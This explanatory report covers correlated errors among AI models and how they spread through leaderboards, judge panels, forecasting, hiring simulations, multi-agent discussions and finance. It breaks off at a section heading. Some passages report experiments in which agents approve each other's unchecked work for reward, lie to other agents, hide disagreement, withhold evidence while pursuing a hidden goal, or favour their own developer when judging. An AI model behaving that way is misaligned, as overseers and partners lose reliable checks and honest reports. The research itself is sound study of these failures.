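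| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs themselves and compared how the models' ratings deviated from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these deviations correlated at about 0.65.

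Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on HELM. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with that information. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did. An owner who replaces a weak model with a better one from another developer may therefore get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those that remain may match other systems' mistakes.

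Models with different brand names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how such overlap affects a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time.

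All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's unanimous answers were still wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. If 45 people choose one answer and 40 another, a model that gives the second answer has hardly made a mistake. But the best single judge also matched or beat the panel on two other sets of sentences, including one where the panel was right 89% of the time.

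Copies of one model can make the same choices even when there is no right answer. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name, Anthropic describes a writing workshop where several agents, given no guidance on subject, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, agents had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

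### When models grade and hire

Shared mistakes distort results when one model marks another's work. Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks a weaker model's answers by comparing them with its own. The weaker model gets 60 right, including 55 that the judge also got right. Both are wrong on 15 questions, and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of them. The judge accepts the 55 correct answers and these 9 wrong ones, so it gives the weaker model a score of 64. If the two had chosen their wrong answers at random from three options, they would have matched on 5 questions on average, and the average score would have been 60, the weaker model's true score.

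A judge instead underrates a model that is better than it, because it rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong. The researchers found both patterns on the leaderboards. Judges often gave especially inflated scores to models from their own developer.

They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the employers used the same model and job description, 75% would get none. Some of those applicants are unsuitable, so excluding them is not a mistake. But a suitable applicant whom one model underrates gains little from applying elsewhere.

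Applicants who get offers can benefit when employers make the same choices, because they can choose among several offers. In a version where each employer had one job to fill, successful applicants got jobs they liked more when every employer used the same model. Applying widely also helped less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

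### Forecasts from three developers' models

Leaderboard questions have answers that are already known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) instead used 568 yes-or-no questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The answers became known between 2019 and 2025. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now far behind the best models, each gave a probability for every question.

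Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The models may have seen some outcomes in training, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with near certainty. The correlation stayed about the same, at 0.78. By the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro puts the figure at 1.3.

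This correlation exaggerates how much the models have in common, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters answer each question with 40% or 60%, chosen by separate coin flips. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions. The better evidence of a common flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes".

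Spiro then looked for signs that the models had influenced people. Metaculus users had forecast 179 of the questions both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Their combined forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but also towards the true outcomes. Once Spiro accounted for this, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so some influence remains possible.

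The models may instead have learned these biases from human writing, as Spiro suggests. Before ChatGPT, people were too ready to predict "yes" on largely the same topics as the models. The comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions, which could be chance.

The human forecasts were much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25. At least for these older models, a group of experienced forecasters was a better check than a second model.

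### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Whether systems agree too much depends on how much agreement to expect from independent ones. Suppose two systems face 100 dangers, of which 80 are easy to spot and 20 are hard:

| | Dangers | Missed by each system | Missed by both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose two systems each miss 10 of 100 dangers, and five of those misses are shared. An analyst who knows only the 10% miss rates expects one shared miss, so the analyst calculates a correlation of 0.44 and concludes that the systems share a flaw. An analyst who also knows which dangers are hard expects five shared misses and sees nothing unusual. Knight and Leveson made the first kind of calculation, because they assumed that a program was equally likely to fail every test, but they listed uneven difficulty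 as a possible explanation for their result.

Counting agreement only when both models are wrong, as in the leaderboard study, removes part of this problem. But some wrong answers can be more tempting than others. If three-quarters of the models that get a question wrong choose the same tempting answer and the rest split evenly between two others, a pair of them will agree 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the HELM figure.

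Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using the leaderboard data. They and many others use "monoculture" to mean separate owners' reliance on the same or very similar models. Garg had worked on the original leaderboard study, and Raghavan had helped start research on monoculture. The three researchers estimated a separate difficulty for each answer option and recalculated the excess agreement between models. It shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models on HELM it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained, and it seemed to be related to whether models shared a family or contributors.

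Jo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the correction. They estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it count as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked independent. The similarities appeared only after they added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement. The HELM result therefore does not show whether its models are independent or all alike.

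Kohli's study partly avoids this circularity because it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. That measure explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer grouping of items. On that task, most of the overlap seems to come from the models rather than the questions, unless models and people find different questions hard.

The reason the systems make the same mistakes affects the remedy, but not how many dangers get through. Both systems in the example miss five either way. If the available information makes a danger hard to spot, another model will probably miss it too, and the owners need a new sensor or source of data. If the models have learned the same flaw, a different kind of model or a person may catch what they miss.

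### When the more accurate tool gives worse results

Warnings about monoculture usually concern sudden shocks, such as the sell-offs that similar risk models can cause, which a later section covers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can also do harm in normal times. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available.

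For example, suppose one of three applicants is excellent and the other two are ordinary. A firm's own evaluator ranks the excellent applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks that applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring the excellent applicant, with firm 1's chance listed first in each cell.

| | Firm 2: own evaluator | Firm 2: algorithm |
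|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: own evaluator** | 44%, 44% | 40.5%, 50.5% |
| **Firm 1: algorithm** | 50.5%, 40.5% | 42.5%, 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, one of them hires the excellent applicant 85% of the time, compared with 88% if both use their own evaluators. The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The loss comes from the second choice. If the algorithm wrongly ranks an ordinary applicant first, the second firm takes the next name on the same faulty list. With separate evaluators, the second firm judges the remaining applicants independently and picks the excellent one over the ordinary one 70% of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires the excellent applicant is then 60% + 40% × 70%, or 88%.

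A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the problem. If it ranked the excellent applicant first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, firms sharing it would succeed 90% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found conditions under which sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps. In one of their examples where sharing hurts, the firms lose about 4% of the value they could have had.

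In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when each firm chooses the advice that is best for itself, the firms together still get at least half the value of the best arrangement, regardless of how many firms and sources of advice there are. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The proof assumes that no applicant has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank two applicants correctly than incorrectly. If advice is systematically biased, the loss can be much larger. They find the result reassuring, although it still allows a loss of up to half.

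The job-market simulations in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* support part of the theory. Among markets where employers used language models, the best applicants were least likely to find jobs when every employer used the same model. But employers did best with the latest model from each of five companies. These models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, but they were accurate enough to outweigh that disadvantage.

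### Getting different mistakes from the same data

If owners cannot find models that differ enough, they could try to train some. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. Its theory covers models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan, and whether such a set of models is possible depends on why a model fails.

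Separate models sometimes make the same mistake because their training data leaves out a group of people. Suppose 1% of good borrowers belong to a group that looks risky by the usual signs, such as people who have just moved to the country. A sample of 100 good borrowers has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including nobody from this group. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, however many models the lenders train. The chance falls to 5% with 300 good borrowers and to 0.7% with 500. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in cases like this, only more data can reliably reduce joint failures. Reducing them by the same factor again takes about the same amount of extra data.

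In other cases, the error comes from the random numbers used in training, for instance to set a model's starting values. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers can then give the correct answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the training method is stable, meaning that with the same random numbers it would usually give the same answer about a person even if it were trained on a different sample of data. The person's result then depends mostly on the random numbers, so each new run gives another chance of a correct answer.

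Let *q* be the chance that one run gets a person wrong and *s* the chance that a new dataset changes the answer. If *q* is below one half, the chance that *k* runs all get the person wrong is at most

(2*q* + √*s*)ᵏ

for at least a share 1 − √*s* of possible datasets. If *q* is 5% and *s* is 1%, three runs all fail at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets.

Stability requires a great deal of data, however, and training each model on a separate sample usually requires less. If each of three models is wrong about someone 5% of the time and their samples are independent, all three are wrong together only 0.0125% of the time. Splitting one dataset in half between two models can also help. Each model is then less accurate, but in the simplest setting, where a perfect rule exists, the theory gives a lower average rate of joint failure than for two copies of a model trained on all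 the data.

Banks that train one fraud model together gain accuracy but lose the protection that comes from making different mistakes. Keeping some of their data separate would not fully restore that protection if they all started from the same pretrained model. Cohen and colleagues leave that situation to future work, but it is the usual one for companies that adapt a language model from one of a few developers.

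## AI agents that pool evidence and check each other's work

Owners can also improve a joint judgement by combining agents that know different things. In the fraud example, only someone who saw all five transfers could recognise the stolen money. Agents could piece such evidence together by talking to one another, without training a common model. In tests, though, groups of language-model agents often judge worse than a single agent that holds all their facts. Some leave decisive facts unused or believe a source that lies. Others approve one another's work without the evidence they are supposed to require.

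### Decisive facts that nobody uses

Suppose four companies' agents have to choose the safer of two data centres, A and B, and every fact counts equally.

| Who knows the facts | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| All four agents | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 1 only | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 only | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 4 only | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 5 |

Each of the four agents knows three facts in favour of A and two in favour of B, so all four would vote for A. Together, their facts favour B by five to three. If one agent discloses the fact that only it knows, the other three see a tie and the agent that spoke still prefers A. No agent prefers B until a second one discloses its private fact, and by then the group may have settled on A.

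Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus introduced it in 1985 to study human groups, according to *Consilience* (2026). People in such groups mostly discuss what every member already knows.

Anthropic tested groups of four Claude agents on hidden-profile tasks, in which each agent has only some of the facts. The agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because the facts all the agents shared favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

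*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested whether groups of agents fail because they don't share their facts or because they reason badly about them. Across 15 older models and 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The researchers then put everything each agent knew into its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they were shared.

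Asking agents to share everything was less effective, and GPT-4.1 groups given that instruction were right only 46.7% of the time in a separate test on three tasks. A short procedure worked better. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. With this procedure, GPT-4.1 groups reached 80% accuracy on the same 18 tasks, and groups using two Gemini models reached 73% and 74%. Separate owners could use it without knowing in advance which of their facts the others lacked.

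### Agents that keep their disagreement to themselves

An agent may also reach the right answer and then go along with a mistaken majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled when a few correct agents can turn a group around. Their model has three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
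- *a* is how often an agent that does this comes to hold that answer itself.
- *γ* is how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the correct answer, after subtracting moves away from it.

A small correct minority grows if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, which means that *c* must be below

*γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

If *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4. When agents hide 30% of their disagreements, correction adds 0.14 to the minority's growth rate and conformity subtracts 0.09, so the minority grows by 5% a round. When they hide half, the minority shrinks by 5% a round.

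In hidden-profile tests with nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their threshold. Instructions to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, while instructions to value cohesion increased it. Switching off the models' reasoning raised the gain from discussion. Reasoning models stated their disagreements more often, but also adopted the majority's answer more readily and shared mainly evidence that supported their own choice.

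The causal evidence is weaker. When Mansuri and colleagues made agents voice every disagreement, only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, gained more from discussion. The other three already gave nearly the same answers in public as in private.

### Sharing facts or sharing estimates

Companies may prefer to exchange probability estimates, as on the computing cluster, because these reveal less than the underlying data. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows that even perfectly accurate estimates can leave out the information the group needs.

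If one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse sent, each can only put the chance of a match at 50%. Combining their estimates still gives 50%, but sharing the connector types would settle the question. In a test with orders and products of this kind, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the specifications gave it in all 60.

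Agents need to share only their probabilities when each has independent evidence about the same danger. Suppose a failure is as likely as not, and three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors warn of a failure, each agent reports a 70% probability. An operator who averages the reports also gets 70%, which underestimates the danger because three independent warnings are stronger evidence than one. Multiplying the odds gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the three agents had all read the same sensor, 70% would be correct, so the operator has to know where each estimate came from.

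### Trusting a source that lies

Information that agents share may be false. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as choosing between routes, using only reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Anthropic did not tell the listener that any source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

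Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the first route and 50 km/h on the second. Two honest scouts report 60 for the first route and the liar reports 20. A listener that trusts everyone averages the reports to 47 and picks the slower route, while one that rejects the liar's report picks the faster route.

Anthropic compared the models with two policies. One averaged all the reports, and the other ignored the liar once two other scouts had contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the second policy. But the lies were scripted, and a liar that chose what to lie about could avoid subjects on which others could contradict it.

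Lies did more damage in group discussions. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), five agents using the same model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5) each saw part of an object's movements and had to work out where it ended up. The groups reached a correct majority in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, and in 14.2% when one agent that knew the answer lied.

False evidence continued to mislead groups after the lying agent was removed. In groups of GPT-5.5 agents, the remaining agents found the right answer in 77.5% of runs when that agent left without giving evidence. They found it in only 31% when the agent gave false evidence before leaving, because honest agents kept repeating the lie.

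A group can also answer correctly and still believe something false. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested groups on healthcare and disaster-response questions, with one agent holding misleading evidence. The groups answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but identified the misleading agent in only 14.3% of cases. The false facts were often irrelevant to the question, but 43% of broader care plans later based on the uncorrected information conflicted with plans based on the correct information. A company that checks only whether past decisions were right could miss such errors until another decision depends on them.

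### Why more scepticism can make things worse

Suppose the four agents choosing a data centre reject any fact that a second agent cannot confirm. This would stop a lone liar, but it would also discard all four private facts, since only one agent knows each of them. The group would be left with three facts in favour of A and one in favour of B, and would choose A again.

In the first of Anthropic's two tests, agents have to doubt a source that contradicts the others. In the second, they have to believe an agent whose evidence goes against the apparent consensus. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical of everyone would improve the first result and worsen the second.

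Yan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added three agents that had never seen the object move. These observers repeated testimony about as often as the other agents but rarely endorsed it. Majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but correct majorities also fell, and more groups ended undecided. That could still be an improvement if acting on a false belief does more harm than waiting.

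Agents need to judge individual claims and sources. *Under the Influence* (2026) proposes that an agent evaluate a recommended action in a separate context, without seeing the adviser's arguments, and keep a running estimate of the adviser's intentions. The agent can then accept a surprising recommendation if the separate evaluation supports it. Evaluation is harder when a claim concerns a private fact, which the agent may be unable to check. The adviser's record then matters more, and reputation systems, discussed later, could help agents track it.

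### Agents that approve each other's work

Agents could catch some of these errors by checking each other's work, but AI checkers can be too lenient even when they have no reason to be. In *TeamBench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 60% of the faulty work it checked, Gemini 3 Flash 77% and GPT-5.4 Mini 36%.

Besides its small pricing test, *Sticky Collusion* studied checkers that gain by accepting. Two agents each tested a piece of code for bugs, then judged whether the other had reached the right conclusion. Under the rules, the agents could accept a conclusion only after seeing the other's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages between the agents were limited to 200, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. However, agents earned points when their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and accepting usually earned more than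 rejecting.

Pairs that never received this reward never accepted each other's work, but many rewarded pairs began to. The researcher saved 15 such pairs for each of three models, then resumed each from the same point under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
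| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the behavior, but the agents' memory of earlier episodes kept it going. Deleting only part of that memory usually did not stop it.

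When the reward had stopped, replacing one agent with a new copy without memory ended joint acceptance, because the copy always refused. The remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Joint acceptance returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new. This is a particular problem for separate owners, because a company can replace or reset its own agent but not its partner's.

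Repairing the channel worked immediately. The researcher told the agents that complete logs would now fit in the channel, and planted faults in one agent's work. Partners that had been accepting work without the logs accepted this faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Before the repair, an agent had to choose between following the rule and earning the likely reward. Once it could read the log, it could do both by giving an accurate verdict.

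"Collusion" may be too strong for some of this behavior. The agents had a rule they could not usefully follow, and much of the work they accepted was sound. In a further test with GPT-6-Luna, none of the agents lied to an auditor to protect a partner, and in only 2 of 27 cases they accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong. Whether the behavior persists may depend on the task. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of testing code, joint acceptance nearly ended once they were told that the reward had stopped.

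### Mixed models and conflicting interests

Anthropic tested only its own Claude models, and most of the other experiments used a single model within each group. Tests of mixed teams have given inconsistent results. In *TeamBench*, a team with a Google planner and an Anthropic worker and checker completed 26.7% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for an all-Anthropic team, at about half the cost, but team rankings changed considerably between runs. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams scored on average 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models in single-model teams, though the mixed teams usually did better on the basic tasks. Neither result shows whether mixed teams are better at finding hidden facts or detecting lies.

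None of the agents in these experiments had real owners with money at stake. In the hidden-profile tests, every agent also had the same goal, so none had a reason to hide a decisive fact. A company's agent might have a reason to hide one, for example if sharing it would lead the group to choose a rival's data centre.

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicting goals in the party game Werewolf, using models from four families. Six villagers try to identify two secret werewolves before the werewolves eliminate them. One villager, the seer, can learn another player's role each night. When the researchers told the seer to care only about its own survival, the share of its messages that revealed its role or its findings fell from 53% to 37%.

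Villagers usually won less often when one of them put its own survival first, although the drop was statistically significant in only a few settings. When one villager secretly wanted the werewolves to win, the drop was larger and more consistent. In both cases, the agent's private reasoning reflected its new goal, but its public messages gave little sign of it. Other companies would normally see only the messages, so they could easily mistake an agent that was holding back evidence for one that had none.

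## Financial firms that act on the same risk estimates

Financial firms rarely tell one another how much they expect to lose, but they can still arrive at similar estimates because many of them apply similar formulas to the same public prices. These estimates often determine how much a firm is allowed to hold, so when the estimates rise, many firms may have to sell at the same time. They then draw on the same limited supply of buyers willing to pay close to the current price, which traders call liquidity.

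### How a risk limit becomes a sale

Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one trading day in a hundred. If daily returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, that loss is 2.33 times the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the returns. A fund with a fixed loss limit can therefore hold at most

position = loss limit / (2.33 × volatility).

Suppose 20 funds each have a loss limit of $10 million and hold as much as the formula allows.

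| Measured daily volatility | Largest position per fund | Each fund must sell | All 20 funds must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $429 million | – | – |
| 2% | $215 million | $215 million | $4.3 billion |
| 2.5% | $172 million | $43 million | $0.9 billion |

Bad news doubles volatility from 1% to 2%, so every fund has to halve its position. The market might easily absorb $215 million in sales from one fund, but $4.3 billion from all 20 pushes prices down. If that raises volatility to 2.5%, the funds have to sell again. They have also lost money, and one that responds by lowering its loss limit to $8 million can hold only $137 million.

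### When the model changes the risk

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) argue in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* that financial firms partly create the volatility they measure, because they trade on the measurement. Risk models usually treat volatility as external to the firm. The paper compares this feedback to London's Millennium Bridge, where a slight sway made pedestrians adjust their stance in the same direction, which made the bridge sway more.

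An earlier paper by the three researchers, *Risk Appetite and Endogenous Risk* (2010), describes the resulting risk as a fixed point, meaning the level of volatility that actually occurs when everyone acts on an estimate of that same level. Suppose each one-point rise in measured volatility causes sales that add another half point. An initial rise of one point then grows to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two points. If the sales add 0.8 points for each one-point rise, the total is five points.

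In the 2013 model, firms with plenty of capital absorb other investors' sales and keep volatility below the level that news alone would cause. Measured risk is therefore low while firms build up large positions. When their capital falls, they have to sell, and volatility rises far above what news alone would cause. Prices of unrelated assets also move together, because the same firms are selling all of them. A fund that spread its money across assets to reduce risk loses that protection while volatility is high.

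Danielsson and colleagues conclude that standard risk models underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in crises. They chose the parameters of their own model for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the model shows how the feedback loop works but not how strong it is in real markets.

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares with statistical models suffered some of their worst losses ever. They bought shares they expected to do well and bet against others in equal amounts, so a general fall in the market should have hurt them little, and the S&P 500 index rose on August 7 and 8, when the losses began. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", although even one such move should practically never happen if returns follow a bell curve.

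Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same type. Each day, the strategy buys the previous day's losers and bets against the previous day's winners. The table shows its returns at two levels of leverage, the ratio of total positions to the fund's own capital.

| Date | Return at 2:1 leverage | Return at 8:1 leverage |
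|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.2% | −4.6% |
| August 8 | −2.8% | −11.3% |
| August 9 | −2.9% | −11.4% |
| August 10 | +5.9% | +23.7% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy lost about 27% of its capital in three days and regained most of the loss on the fourth. A fund that had halved its positions by then would have regained only about 12% of its capital.

Competition had encouraged high leverage. The strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007 as more money went into similar trades. By 2007, a fund would have needed leverage of about 9:1 to earn what it had earned at 2:1 in 1998.

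The reported losses and the simulated rebound are well documented, but their cause is inferred. Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales would have hurt funds with similar portfolios, some of which then cut their own positions. The rebound supports this explanation, because prices would recover after forced sales but not after bad news about the companies.

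In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to simulate a simple market-making strategy, which earns money by buying from people in a hurry to sell and reselling later. The simulated strategy lost money that week, and they inferred that real market makers withdrew starting on August 8, leaving fewer buyers. They still called their explanation speculative, since nobody outside the funds could see who had sold what.

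It is also uncertain how much the funds' software had in common. Khandani and Lo note that many managers used portfolio software from a few suppliers, such as MSCI Barra, which could have given them similar holdings. But funds that study the same data with separately written programs can also end up with similar holdings.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Regulators could see much more of what happened on May 6, 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission published their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

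On May 6, 2010, markets were already nervous about Europe's economy. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, according to the regulators' description quoted in an LSE blog. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' warning that such programs are especially dangerous if they ignore prices.

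High trading volume doesn't always mean there are plenty of buyers. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the buyers quickly resell those contracts to one another and volume doubles to 40,000, the program then sells 3,600, even though nobody wants to keep more contracts than before.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, traded over 27,000 futures contracts in about 15 seconds that afternoon but added only about 200 to their holdings. Other traders bought the falling futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover.

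The regulators' findings are stronger evidence than the August 2007 simulations, but they do not show that the traders shared a model. The regulators blamed the interaction between the selling program and other firms' trading algorithms. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

Neither episode involved language models, but both show that automated traders can drain liquidity together, whether they use similar strategies or merely react to one another.

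### Do language-model traders follow the crowd?

In economics, a trader herds when it ignores its own information and follows other traders. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated other researchers' herding experiment with four language models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. The models, which are now old, were two Claude models, Llama 3 and Nova Pro.

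In the version where herding can be profitable, an asset may be worth 0 or 100, and each informed trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The traders also see earlier trades, but the price reacts slowly to those trades. In one round, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale.

| Private signal | Estimated value from the signal alone | Estimated value including earlier trades |
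|---|---|---|
| Good | 70 | 96 |
| Bad | 30 | 83 |

A trader that uses only its own signal buys if the signal is good and sells if it is bad. A trader that also learns from the earlier trades buys in either case, because its estimate is above 62 after either signal. This herding is more profitable than trading on the signal alone.

The professionals herded in about 6% of decisions and the models in none. The models relied on their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. But when Hansen and Lee (2026) added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average expected payoff rose from 3.80 to 14.95. A trading firm would therefore have good reason to give its agents such guidance.

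Liu, discussing *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, objected that the human results date from before 2009 and that nearly all the information available to AI is public. This limits how well the experiment's results apply to real markets. If two firms give the same model the same news, it may recommend that both sell. They could then sell at the same time without herding, since neither is following the other.

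Other experiments have also found that models trade more calmly than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models usually kept prices near an asset's underlying value and produced smaller bubbles than people typically do. Their final portfolios were also more alike. However, the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites a test in which models copied analysts' ratings from their prompts.

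### When similar trading steadies or disrupts a market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly AI models trade when they don't observe one another. Seven models responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each trade that could be explained by a gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. These remainders were more alike among more capable models. Sharing a developer made no significant difference, although seven models are too few to rule one out.

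In a simulated market, this similarity made prices more accurate when the agents had good information. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. Replacing random traders with language-model agents brought the price closer to the true value, because all the agents bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high.

The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. An agent that believes this and sees a value of $120 will estimate the true value at $92 to $96. If the price is $100, it will sell when it should buy. With only language-model agents in the market, the average gap between price and true value grew to between five and seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% under neutral commentary.

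This was a severe test, because the commentary told the agents to trade on the lower value and no agent had another source. Each simulated market also used only one model, so the results do not show whether a market with a mix of models would have been less affected by the false story.

### Trading programs that hold back

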